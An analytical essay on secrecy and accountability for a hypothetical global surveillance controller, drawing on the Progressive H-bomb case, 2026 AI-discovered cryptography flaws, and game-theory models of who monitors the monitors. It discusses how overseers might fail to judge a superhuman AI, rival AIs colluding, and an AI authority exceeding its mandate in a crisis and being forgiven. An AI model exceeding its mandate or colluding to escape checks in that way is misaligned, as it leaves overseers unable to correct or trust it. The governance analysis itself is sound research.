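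The censorship lasted six months. Other writers worked out the secret independently. One of them, Chuck Hansen, described it in a letter to a senator, and a small newspaper printed the letter in defiance of court orders. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine ran Morland's article unaltered in November. According to Parker's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (2009), Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent in cases about classified information.

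Morland replies to Warren that secrecy protects bad policy. The journalists' organization IRE summarizes his article as arguing that secrecy shields the weapons from the American public, not from foreign spies. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) writes that for almost three decades, the opinions of people who didn't know the secret didn't count. Insiders therefore didn't have to answer these critics.

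The trial was a small example. Morland and his editors refused security clearances, which they thought would gag them permanently, so they could not attend the closed hearings or read the secret evidence. Their lawyers did get clearances and learned that Morland had made a mistake about how the bomb works, but he found out only after the case was over.

Warren was probably right that voters can decide how many bombs to build without seeing a diagram of one, but Morland was right that officials can use the diagram to dismiss anyone who hasn't seen it. A controller's officials could likewise tell every critic that she would agree with them if she knew what they know. One remedy is to show the secret to some of the critics, as the trial did by giving new clearances to 68 people, 45 of them on the defense side. If each had a 1 percent chance of deciding to publish, the chance of at least one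 leak would have been about 50 percent. In Morland's account, though, the secret came out through people who had worked it out for themselves.

It is hard to tell whether publication did any harm. Morland points out that more than twenty years later, the same five countries were still the only ones acknowledged to have hydrogen bombs. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had told him that millions would suffer, later wrote that he had changed his mind. But a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and very few countries had the materials for one. The case may show that publishing a design is fairly safe when the materials are scarce.

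### Watching the ingredients instead

In his Practical Ethics post, Armstrong argues that if the authorities watched everyone and every gram of uranium in the world, they would no longer need to keep the plans of the atomic bomb secret, because nobody could build one discreetly. He calls this an extreme example, but it illustrates a trade in which the more closely a controller watches the public, the fewer secrets it needs to keep from them.

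Two physicists argued over a milder version while *The Progressive* was fighting its case. In letters later posted as *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence* (Bethe and Kidder, 2002), the weapons designer Ray Kidder wrote that the only real limit on the spread of nuclear weapons was the supply of fissile material. He thought secrecy gave people a false sense of security and distracted them from controlling that material. Hans Bethe, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, answered that secrecy had delayed other countries by years. By his count, the French had needed ten years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, although they badly wanted one and had excellent scientists. He was most worried about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not quite be able to find the main idea without help.

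Bethe worried about governments, which could make their own fissile material and keep inspectors out. A global controller could overrule governments, so Armstrong's trade would work better under one than it could have in 1979.

Controlling materials works less well for pathogens than for uranium. Bostrom notes that such controls fail when too many parts of the economy need the materials, or when they are already everywhere. He suggests that biology still has some bottlenecks. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. While that arrangement lasted, publishing a dangerous sequence would do less harm. But unlike uranium, pathogens reproduce, so one missed order might be enough to cause a disaster. The Federation of American Scientists anticipated this difficulty when it told Warren's court that research on recombinant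 DNA might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, and also raise policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

Armstrong's trade hardly works for software, because an attack on a computer system needs no rare ingredients. Anyone who understands a flaw in the system can write the attack on an ordinary laptop and copy it for free, so a controller that published the flaw would have to watch what everybody typed. However, people can replace flawed software, and knowing about the flaw is much less dangerous once they have.

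### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

AI companies faced this problem in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with one of the company's AI models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and the company published both.

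It was more careful with later findings. On December 2, US agencies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. Three days later, in a joint statement with its competitor OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the newer "post-quantum" standards were unaffected because they rest on different mathematics. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

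The public therefore learned of the danger and what to do about it, but not how to exploit the flaw. People can switch to the new standards without understanding the flaw, and the two companies plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. The announcement still created an attention hazard, because codebreakers now know there is something to find. But the secret will lose most of its value as others switch, except for reading old messages that someone has already recorded. A recipe for a pathogen, by contrast, might never become safe to publish.

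Outsiders found it much harder to learn what the government had done. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. Two days later, the NSA disputed the reports of a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

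The official warnings were confusing too. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the NSA, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three agencies said in a statement the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, and ordinary readers had no way to check. Hiding the flaw didn't require all this uncertainty. A government could confirm that it had asked for a pause without revealing which cipher was weak, though rivals would then learn how seriously it took the findings.

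In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended looking for such weaknesses, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in support. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. A pause mainly leaves defenders with less time if others are close behind, but if they are far behind, the intelligence officials have a point, because research produces something to steal. Bostrom gave a similar warning about military research in 2011, saying that a country's discoveries can leak and arm its enemies. The case for a pause therefore depends largely on how far behind the rivals are, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

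### Four things a controller might hide

Information that is no use for making a weapon can still help someone who is making one. A plotter who knows which purchases set off an alarm can buy something else, and one who knows that the police are coming can leave. In Bostrom's terms this is an enemy hazard, meaning that an opponent becomes stronger by learning something. How good an excuse it is for secrecy depends on what the controller wants to hide:

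- *Methods:* how it detects threats, including where its sensors are and what its software looks for.
- *Targets:* whom it is watching.
- *Live operations:* what it is doing right now, such as raiding a building.
- *Rules:* what it forbids, and what its officials may do to enforce the ban.

Delayed disclosure works best for live operations. A raid is over in hours, and the plotters then know about it anyway. Warren also considered timing when he distinguished his case from that of the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish. The study described events from three to twenty years earlier, whereas he thought the bomb article was more like a report of troop movements in wartime. The comparison is weak because bomb designs don't go out of date as quickly as troop movements. A fixed delay would suit troop movements, but it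 would eventually release any recipe in the controller's files. The charter would have to exempt recipes, and someone outside the controller would have to check that officials didn't use the exemption to hide their mistakes.

Delaying disclosure also works for most targets of surveillance, since an investigation eventually ends. But many suspects would be innocent, and publishing their names could ruin them. The authority could tell them privately that it had watched them and publish only how many people it had watched.

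Methods are harder to disclose, because a controller might use the same one for decades. Some would still work if published. A radiation detector at the only gate catches smugglers even if they know it is there, but software that looks for suspicious purchases may be useless once people know which purchases it flags. Cryptographers publish their systems because, as Anthropic and OpenAI put it, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". A controller could likewise publish the methods that would still work, and disclose the others when it stops using them.

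The length of the delay matters too. A 1970 Defense Department report concluded that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years. If that is roughly right, a controller that published after five years would often be revealing information that was no longer secret. Without a fixed date, secrecy can last much longer than its purpose. Some of the government's affidavits from the hydrogen bomb case still had long blank passages twenty-two years later.

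Secret rules are the hardest kind of secrecy to defend. People can't obey a rule they have never heard of, and can't tell whether an official has broken it. Publishing the rule later doesn't help much, since people have to live under it in the meantime. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he also thinks the government handled the encryption problem well. A company presumably finds out when the government rejects one of its models, but outsiders can't tell whether the government treats all companies alike.

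The best defense of a secret rule is that the rule may be an information hazard. A law against combining two common chemicals, for example, would reveal which two to combine. A controller could usually avoid this by publishing a broader rule, such as a ban on making anything that could kill a million people, and giving the dangerous details to a court. Or it could publish the ban and hide the reason, as the government in Bostrom's story might do if it banned glass. People would resent that, but they would know what they were not allowed to own.

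### When there are only hours

Some threats might leave a controller only hours to act, which is too little time for a public debate, or even for a committee to read the evidence. This is an argument against making the controller ask for permission, but not much of one against watching it, because filming a raid or having to publish the footage a year later would not slow the raid down.

The bigger danger is that officials will keep the powers they took in a hurry. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses the example of ancient Rome, where the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months. Cincinnatus, the most famous, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost thinks such limits worked because the dictator was only somewhat more powerful than his fellow citizens, who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused.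 Modern emergency powers have tended to grow and to outlast their emergencies. An AI authority that ended a crisis by exceeding its mandate might also easily win approval afterwards, because people would be grateful.

Urgency could justify some secrecy about a live operation, but not about how long emergency powers last or how often the controller has used them.

### When people cannot judge what they see

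Most of Rost's paper is about a deeper problem with watching an AI. He argues that theories of good government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. He tests this on an imaginary AI that is far more capable than any human institution and has a limited job, such as monitoring existential risks. Humans can suspend or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds would remain even if its designers had largely succeeded.

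He compares it with a central bank, which also knows more than the people who oversee it. Three things keep a central bank accountable:

1. It publishes minutes and holds press conferences.
2. Its leaders have to testify before the legislature.
3. Politicians can replace those leaders when their terms end.

These checks are fairly independent. A bank that explains itself badly in public may still face hard questions in the legislature, and a governor who answers them badly may lose the job. Rost thinks the checks work because legislators, with help from staff economists, can judge for themselves whether the bank is meeting its inflation target. Overseers of a much more capable AI could read its reasons and question it, but they couldn't follow the reasons or evaluate the answers. They also might not know when to punish it or whether it could avoid the punishment. All three checks would fail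 together because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge.

A global controller would be harder to judge by its results than a central bank. A central bank's results appear in the inflation figures, but a controller succeeds when nothing happens. People would see a year without a catastrophe whether the controller was excellent, was useless, or had invented the threats. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by outcomes, but preventing human extinction may be one of the areas where that is hardest.

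However, Rost's conclusion depends on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque if people don't have access to it, which more disclosure would fix. His example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit more crimes. Its developer kept its workings secret for commercial reasons, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it in sentencing provided they were warned about its limits. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow it even with full access, so more disclosure wouldn't help. Rost expects the reasoning of an AI far more capable than humans to be incomprehensible, because the AI would lose its advantage if it used only reasoning that humans can follow.

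That doesn't quite follow, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, gives an example from the July attacks. The attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see that it recovers the keys without understanding how the AI thought of it. The AES result is harder to check. Computer-checked proofs can help with results like that, but experts still have to make sure the theorem means what people think it means.

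A controller could safely demonstrate some of its claims, as with the HAWK attack. If it said that a lock was defective, it could open the lock in front of an audience. It could not safely demonstrate others, such as a claim that a certain virus would kill a billion people. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors could partly oversee stronger AI models. He also admits that better engineering might solve the real problem if it turns out to be opacity. His argument is therefore strongest for claims that are both beyond human understanding and too dangerous to test.

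### Letting AIs check one another

Brin (2026) offers a different answer to the problem of superior minds, proposing that AIs hold each other accountable, much as rival lawyers, businesses and scientists do. He says this kind of competition is the only method that has ever tamed human predators. Applied to a controller, the proposal would extend his reciprocal transparency to watchers as clever as the controller itself. If one AI proposed closing a laboratory, another could check its reasoning for mistakes, and people would hear from both.

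Rost agrees that several AIs with different goals could make the system less dependent on any one of them, but he doesn't think this would make their reasoning understandable. Somebody would still have to decide which AI was right, just as rival lawyers need a judge and rival scientists need experiments or colleagues who can follow the argument. The AIs might also share a flaw or collude, as might the parts of the Foresight Institute's shield.

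In the hydrogen bomb case, Judge Warren had to choose between experts who knew more than he did. He had stacks of sworn statements from distinguished scientists on both sides. He considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him, but decided that it would only add more conflicting opinions. He relied heavily on Bethe, the most famous of the scientists. A public listening to rival AIs might likewise trust whichever had the best reputation.

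Kidder began writing to Bethe about a week after the ruling. They went through the evidence article by article, and each could follow the other's arguments. Kidder reads Bethe's last letter, a cryptic handwritten note, as a concession. If he is right, two experts of similar ability privately settled a question that the judge had got wrong, but the public could not read their letters until 2002.

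## Thought experiments and arithmetic on small and large threats

The public's need to see an authority's work depends partly on which threats the authority may act on. If it could act only against attempts to end civilization, it would seldom have a reason to search a house, so outsiders could ask about every search. If it also caught burglars, it would search houses so often that an official could hide a search motivated by a grudge among the others.

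### A controller that ignores small crimes

Leong (2020) proposed the narrow kind of surveillance in a forum post, *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?* Leong shares Bostrom's worry about small groups with superweapons, and thinks only mass surveillance could completely prevent their use. Leong thinks education would have to amount to brainwashing to achieve this, and finds the idea of engineering people to be less violent terrifying too. The surveillance Leong suggests could be "minimally-invasive", looking only for threats above a certain scale. Better technology might even prevent humans from seeing anything else.

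Leong doesn't say where the threshold should be, and choosing one is hard. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, civilization falls because hundreds of people, acting separately, each destroy a city. A controller that ignored anything smaller than Bostrom's definition of devastation, about 1.2 billion deaths at today's population, would stop none of these attacks. The threshold would have to be closer to the loss of a city.

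A camera also can't show the scale of a plan. Someone stirring a liquid in a garage might be making beer, a pipe bomb or a pandemic pathogen, and the system would have to examine all three activities to determine which to ignore. So the threshold would limit what officials learn and what they may do, but the sensors would collect nearly as much as they would without it.

Bostrom's criterion is whether nearly everyone strongly opposes an act, regardless of its scale. It would cover ordinary murder, which Leong's system would ignore.

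A student of information science who posts as evelynciara replied to Leong that governments would lobby to use the system for other purposes, such as fighting conventional terrorism, until it became an ordinary mass surveillance system. The student also doubted that people would trust a promise of privacy, even a true one, and preferred targeted record-keeping. American gun dealers must keep sales records for at least twenty years, and biotechnology companies could do something similar. Leong agreed that the proposed system would be terrifying, but thought its absence might be worse, because record-keeping would probably break down once one person could kill thousands or millions. This is a fair objection to relying on record-keeping, but it doesn't address the concern about lobbying.

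### Why governments would widen it

Finance ministers would have a budgetary reason to lobby for the system to report ordinary crimes. Bostrom remarks that his High-tech Panopticon, at $140 per person per year, would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. For 8 billion people, it would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. A system that recorded burglaries but didn't report them would cost about as much and save almost none of that spending.

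This could happen without any bad faith. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) describes several ways a modest legal step can make a larger one more likely. *Slippery Slope June*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post based on that article, gives an example about street cameras. Suppose 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60 percent want cameras with both. Suppose also that 30 percent of each pro-camera group would vote no because of the cost.

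The limited cameras win with 56 percent of the vote (70 percent of 80). Face recognition would have won only 42 percent at that point. But once the cameras are up, the cost objection disappears, and face recognition passes with 60 percent. The voters who wanted only the limited cameras have helped bring about something they oppose, even though everybody voted sincerely and nobody changed their mind.

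The numbers are invented, and the example depends on a majority having wanted face recognition all along. If most people wanted a controller to deal only with existential threats, this mechanism would not widen its mandate. Volokh discusses other mechanisms that might, including a gradual change in what people regard as normal. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that small intrusions have this effect, since people now carry the kind of cameras they once resisted. Bostrom adds that society could end up with full surveillance without deciding to, through consumer apps, profitable advertising and outrage over child abuse. Prohibitions can also grow harsher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) considers people who would rather keep marijuana legal but, once it is banned, prefer harsh enforcement to a ban that people ignore.

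Volokh suggests preventing the cameras from acquiring face recognition either through a constitutional barrier or by buying cameras that can't run the software. The second option suits a global controller better, because a controller able to overrule governments might also overrule a constitution. For example, the controller could be given radiation detectors, which can't recognize a burglar, instead of a camera around everyone's neck, which can recognize nearly anything.

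Rules about accidental discoveries matter too. In the Cato Institute's *A Reply to Epstein & Pilon on NSA's Metadata Program*, Julian Sanchez points out that American law lets agencies keep evidence of crimes "totally unrelated to intelligence matters" that they find during intelligence surveillance. Under that rule, a controller allowed to search for only a few threats could still prosecute many kinds of crime. According to IAI's *Under Surveillance*, British councils have used powers meant for terrorism and serious crime to investigate dog fouling.

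Firm limits might also make a controller easier to create. Volokh observes that people often reject a useful measure because they fear what will follow it, and that they can be more willing to accept small burdens on a right when that right is secure. States might likewise accept a narrow controller only if they were confident it would stay narrow.

### Enforcing every law

A wide mandate would also change the effect of existing laws, many of which are tolerable only because the police rarely enforce them. In his Practical Ethics post, Armstrong proposes that society repeal any law it couldn't bear to see enforced consistently, starting with drug laws. A commenter there hoped for sensors that detect only "really bad things", but feared that they would lead to too many people being imprisoned under laws that are now only partly enforced.

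Armstrong's test assumes that people can tell in advance which laws are bad, but Schneier's point about how social change begins counts against this. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), which he wrote with Jon Penney, describes how same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana went from immoral and illegal, to moral but illegal, to moral and legal. Perfect enforcement might have prevented the middle stage. Schneier had earlier used the example of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. He thinks that with modern surveillance, speakeasies could not have stayed secret, fewer people would have questioned the ban, and it might have lasted to this day.

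Perfect enforcement might also have ended Prohibition sooner, by fining every senator who drank. But that would work only if the system did fine senators, and officials could easily exempt them. A reader of the 2026 essay cites the lawyer Harvey Silverglate, who argues that ordinary Americans unwittingly commit about three federal crimes a day. If that is even roughly true, officials with a wide mandate and good cameras could find a lawful reason to arrest nearly anyone they disliked. A watcher who checked each arrest would find a real offense every time, so to detect this abuse, the watcher would have to compare the arrests with all the similar offenses that officials let go.

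### A system that stays switched off

Bostrom considers building the whole surveillance system in advance but using very little of it until a threat appears. The system would take years to build, whereas a blogger might work out how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since somebody might use the full system to impose totalitarian rule. The phrase had been the headline of a 2013 Salon article about Sanchez's post.

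Bostrom quotes the warning from that Cato Institute post. Sanchez imagines compulsory cameras in every home that work only when a court issues a warrant, and supposes that officials obey the rules scrupulously for many years. He objects that the cameras would be hard to remove and would be "too potent a tool of control" if they fell into the hands of someone malicious, panicked or overconfident. A clean record would not answer this objection, because it shows only how past officials behaved. According to Lehigh University's *Digital Privacy Expert Warns of Threat of an Authoritarian State*, Sanchez told an audience there that the United States already has such an architecture.

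Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and so reduce the risk of totalitarianism overall. This could be right, but supporters of almost any surveillance system could make the same argument at almost any time.

Outsiders could check fairly easily whether a standby system is off. But it couldn't stay off all the time. Bostrom notes that bugs and design flaws may become apparent only after a period of normal operation, so engineers would have to test the system on real people, and each test would involve real surveillance. A charter could limit the length of the tests and require the controller to announce them, so that any other activity would be a violation.

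### A thousand innocent people for each plotter

Suppose someone turns the key. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. Take exactly one in a million, and assume that all of them are plotting now. Let the system detect 99.9 percent of plotters and raise a false alarm for 0.1 percent of everyone else, which is probably generous. In a world of 8 billion people:

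- There are 8,000 plotters. The system flags 7,992 and misses 8.
- There are almost 8 billion other people, and it flags about 8 million of them.
- So it flags about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter.

The Week's *The simple math problem that blows apart the NSA's surveillance justifications* gets the same ratio for terrorists. The accuracy of the system matters less than the rarity of its targets. If only one in a hundred of those 8,000 people were plotting at any given time, the ratio would be about 100,000 to one.

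The result also depends on how often the system makes a decision. If it judged everyone once a day, with independent errors, about 31 percent of innocent people would set off an alarm at least once a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). Schneier on Security's *Data Mining for Terrorists* counts events such as phone calls and purchases. With a trillion events a year in the United States, ten real plots and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, there would be a billion false alarms for every real plot, and the police would have to investigate 27 million false alarms a day.

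A real program did worse than these assumptions. The NSA's *SKYNET* slides describe software for picking out couriers from phone records. At a setting where it missed half of the couriers, it still had a false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent. That rate would produce about 99,000 false alarms among the 55 million phone identifiers in the agency's larger test set. Even those rates are doubtful. In Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the statistician Patrick Ball objects that the agency's seven known terrorists were too few to train and test the software properly.

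Bostrom gives a lower figure, predicting that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also mentions jailing anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 percent chance of attempting such an attack. At exactly 1 percent, that means 99 innocent people per plotter, about the same ratio. In the example above, a flagged person has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being a plotter, so even the frightened public Bostrom imagines would need better evidence than the alarm before jailing anyone. Reaching a hundred innocent people per plotter would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, and the controller would still be jailing 800,000 innocent people.

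Bostrom suggests gentler responses in his footnotes, such as barring suspects from dangerous materials or making only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. These make a false alarm much less harmful, but they don't help catch the eight plotters the system missed. If one person could kill billions, eight would be too many, and officials would want a more sensitive setting, which would flag more innocent people.

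Outsiders could check some of this without seeing live surveillance. *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, proposes that governments choose a setting with an acceptable false-alarm rate, run the software on messages already known to be criminal to see how many it catches, and report their false-alarm rates. A controller could measure false alarms using recordings of volunteers. Measuring how many real threats the software catches would be much harder, because nobody has a collection of recordings of people preparing to end civilization.

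### A hundred viewers and ten votes

Bostrom's panels of random citizens could help separate the 8,000 plotters from the 8 million others. For each suspicious clip, the AI would hide the person's identity and send the clip to 100 people. If at least 10 voted to investigate, the authorities would receive the original.

How well this works depends on how suspicious people are. If the viewers decide independently, and each has the same chance of wrongly flagging a harmless clip, the binomial distribution gives the chance of ten or more votes:

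| Chance that a viewer flags a harmless clip | Harmless clips that go forward | Out of 8 million false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 0.003% | fewer than 300 |
| 5% | about 2.8% | about 225,000 |
| 10% | about 55% | about 4.4 million |

The panel filters very well when viewers are calm but hardly at all when they are five times as suspicious, and people would probably be most suspicious just after an attack.

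The panel can also miss real plots. If 15 percent of viewers recognize the danger in a clip, it goes forward about 94 percent of the time, but if only 5 percent do, it goes forward less than 3 percent of the time. Ten random people in a hundred might well recognize a bomb, but that many are less likely to recognize a dangerous virus, because most people can't tell dangerous lab work from harmless lab work.

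A single round of 8 million false alarms would require 800 million viewings. If there were a round every day, each person on Earth would have a clip to watch every ten days. At five minutes a clip, the viewing would occupy 8.3 million people for eight hours a day. Leong's threshold would help, because a system that ignored burglary would presumably send out fewer clips.

The calculation also assumes that viewers make unrelated mistakes, but people learn many of the same fears from neighbors, newspapers and films. Suppose viewers wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless clips that show an unpopular minority and 2 percent of other harmless clips, and that the minority appears in one clip out of twenty. The average rate is then 2.4 percent. If that rate applied to every clip, the panel would forward about 0.015 percent of them. With the uneven rates, it would forward about 2.7 percent, roughly 180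 times as many, and nearly all of those would show the minority. Blurring faces would help only a little, because viewers could still see clothes and kitchens and hear the language. A larger panel wouldn't help, because the new viewers would have the same prejudice.

### Turning the panel on the officers

The same kind of panel could watch the freedom officers. It could see what an officer saw and then did, and with ten votes it could send the case to a court outside the controller.

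False alarms would make up a much smaller share of the flags here, because misconduct is presumably more common than plots to destroy the world. Suppose one decision in a thousand is abusive, and use the same test as before, with 99.9 percent detection and 0.1 percent false alarms. Out of a million decisions, the test would flag 999 abuses and 999 proper decisions. That is one false alarm for each real abuse, compared with a thousand for each plotter. Each false alarm would also do less harm, since an innocent officer would have to answer questions rather than go to jail.

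The controller should not choose which clips the panel sees. If an outside body drew 1 percent of decisions at random, an officer who abused the system once would probably escape review, but for one who did it a hundred times, the chance that at least one abuse would be reviewed is about 63 percent. Random selection would therefore be better at catching repeated abuse than a single terrible act, which would take a complaint or a whistleblower to detect.

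Prejudice would now have the opposite effect and hide abuses. If officers harassed a group that made up 5 percent of the viewers, and only members of that group objected, the case would go forward less than 3 percent of the time. If the group made up 15 percent of the viewers, it would go forward about 94 percent of the time. Very few peoples make up 15 percent of humanity. The citizens of a country of 80 million make up 1 percent of humanity, so a random world panel would practically never forward an abuse that only they recognized. The panel would need extra members from wherever the officer was working, or a rule that let a few members forward a case by themselves.

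A narrow mandate would limit how often these viewers had to look into strangers' homes, because officers would open fewer feeds.

### What each mandate would miss

Under a narrow mandate, outsiders can judge each intervention by a simple test, whether it concerned a possible catastrophe. A commenter on the CITP post points out that a flagged conversation should be judged by whether it belongs to the conspiracy named in the warrant, and a conversation about some other crime doesn't. Suppose a controller searches a house for a pathogen and finds marijuana. Under a narrow mandate, the search counts as a false alarm and appears in the error rate, but under a wide one it counts as a successful drug raid. The wider the mandate, the more of the controller's mistakes will look like successes, and an official who wanted to search a dissident's house could rely on finding something to justify it.

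But a narrow controller could overlook a threat that starts small. Bostrom imagines a "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join it. It begins as a few murderers, a matter for the local police, but might be too big to stop by the time it crossed Leong's threshold. Harms that add up pose a similar problem. If a technology devastates civilization once half of humanity uses it, each user is responsible for about one four-billionth of the disaster. A threshold for single acts would miss them all, while one for kinds of acts would let the controller police something trivial that billions of people do.

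The second difficulty may be less serious than it looks. Bostrom notes that in cases like global warming, dangerous emissions build up slowly, governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few escape punishment. Controlling these emissions doesn't require anyone to wear a camera. The mob is a harder case, because waiting makes it dangerous. A charter could let the controller ask an outside court for permission to act against one named threat below the threshold, for a few months at a time, and publish each request. A growing list of renewals would be an early sign of scope creep.

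## Formal models of who guards the guardians

A court that reviews a controller's requests, or a panel that reviews its officers, could become lazy or corrupt. Anyone appointed to watch the court would need watching too. Economists have studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others do. Their models can't predict how a controller's officials would behave, but they show which assumptions must hold for a system of oversight to work.

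### Turning the chain into a circle

The question of who will guard the guards comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who expected the guards to be corrupt too. In his Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) replied that the chain of guards doesn't have to be endless. Suppose guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. If guard 1 also watches guard 3, three guards are enough.

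Hurwicz adds the condition that watching someone must make that person truthful, which is a large part of what the designer of a controller would want to prove. Suppose a guard gains g by cheating, her watcher catches her with probability p, and the penalty is F. She stays honest if pF is greater than g. If all three guards do their jobs, p is high and nobody gains by cheating. But if all three are lazy, p is zero and everyone gains by cheating. Either state could last, so arranging the guards in a circle doesn't determine which one a controller would get.

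Hurwicz also explains why good rules don't enforce themselves. Players are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them can gain by changing only her own move, and some conclude that such an arrangement needs no enforcement. Hurwicz objects that this counts only the legal moves. In what he calls the "true game", people can also take bribes or falsify records, and a rule works only if those moves benefit them less than the legal ones do.

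He thinks voters can sometimes hold the guardians to account. If the police and their supervisors are corrupt, citizens can vote the supervisors out, which gives the next ones a reason to control the police. This assumes free elections, but a controller that could watch everyone might learn who was organizing against it. The voters' power also comes from removing people, so a public that could only watch would not have the same effect.

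Ambition can also help expose corruption. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials ran a sting operation that also advanced their careers. Finally, he believes that some people are "intervenors", whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or prestige to discourage it in others. He thinks they may be rare, but that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them.

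### Planting violations for the watchers to find

Even an honest watcher may not bother to look. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant, and Bob, who is supposed to count the till every night and report any missing money. If Ann pays Bob the same whatever he reports, he can skip the counting, but if she pays him extra for reporting missing money, he can report a loss that didn't happen.

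Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. When she has taken money, she pays Bob only if he reports a gap. When she hasn't, she pays him only if he reports no gap. Bob now has to count the till to know which report will earn his wage.

Let q be the share of nights on which Ann takes money, c the cost to Bob of counting, and r his wage. If he counts, he always earns the wage and is left with r − c. If he doesn't count, his best guess is that nothing is missing, provided Ann takes money on fewer than half the nights. That guess earns him (1 − q)r on average. So he counts if

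r − c > (1 − q)r, or more simply qr > c.

With c = 10 and r = 1,000, Bob does better by counting than by guessing only if Ann takes money on more than 1 percent of nights. At 2 percent, counting leaves him with 990 and guessing leaves him with 980 on average. If counting revealed a gap only half the time, she would have to take money on more than 2 percent of nights. If counting cost him more than half his wage, no rate of theft would make it worthwhile, because a guess is right half the time even when Ann takes money on half of the nights.

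Governments already use similar tests. Rahman mentions American airport screeners, whose supervisors superimpose images of bombs on their X-ray screens, and government investigators who smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the guards. For a global controller, an outside body could occasionally tell a freedom officer to open a consenting volunteer's feed without good reason, and then see whether the reviewers noticed. The outside body would have to deposit a sealed list of the tests in advance, because otherwise an officer who really had spied on someone could say it was a test.

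Under this contract, however, if a waiter steals from the till, Bob will find a gap that Ann didn't create and lose his wage for reporting it. Rahman's full model avoids this by making the worker's pay also depend on the monitor's report, so the worker breaks the rules only when the employer secretly asks him to. But a controller's officers might have stronger motives than pay, and the abuses that matter are the ones that the outside body didn't plan. The outside body could also pay reviewers for any real abuse that an investigator confirms, but then somebody would have to make sure the investigator was honest.

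Somebody also has to fill the role of Ann, the employer in Rahman's model. Rahman assumes that she keeps her promises, and in one version of the model the payments among her staff cancel out, so she has no money at stake. He concludes that nobody needs to monitor her. A controller's own director would be a poor choice for this role, since she would look better if the reviewers found nothing. The role would suit a body that gained nothing from either a clean or a bad record.

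### Showing results and showing decisions

The watchers in Rahman's model have to find out whether someone broke a rule, but much of a controller's work would involve difficult judgments, such as whether a laboratory is dangerous. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, argues that the public should see how such judgments turn out, but that letting the public see the judgments themselves can make experts perform worse.

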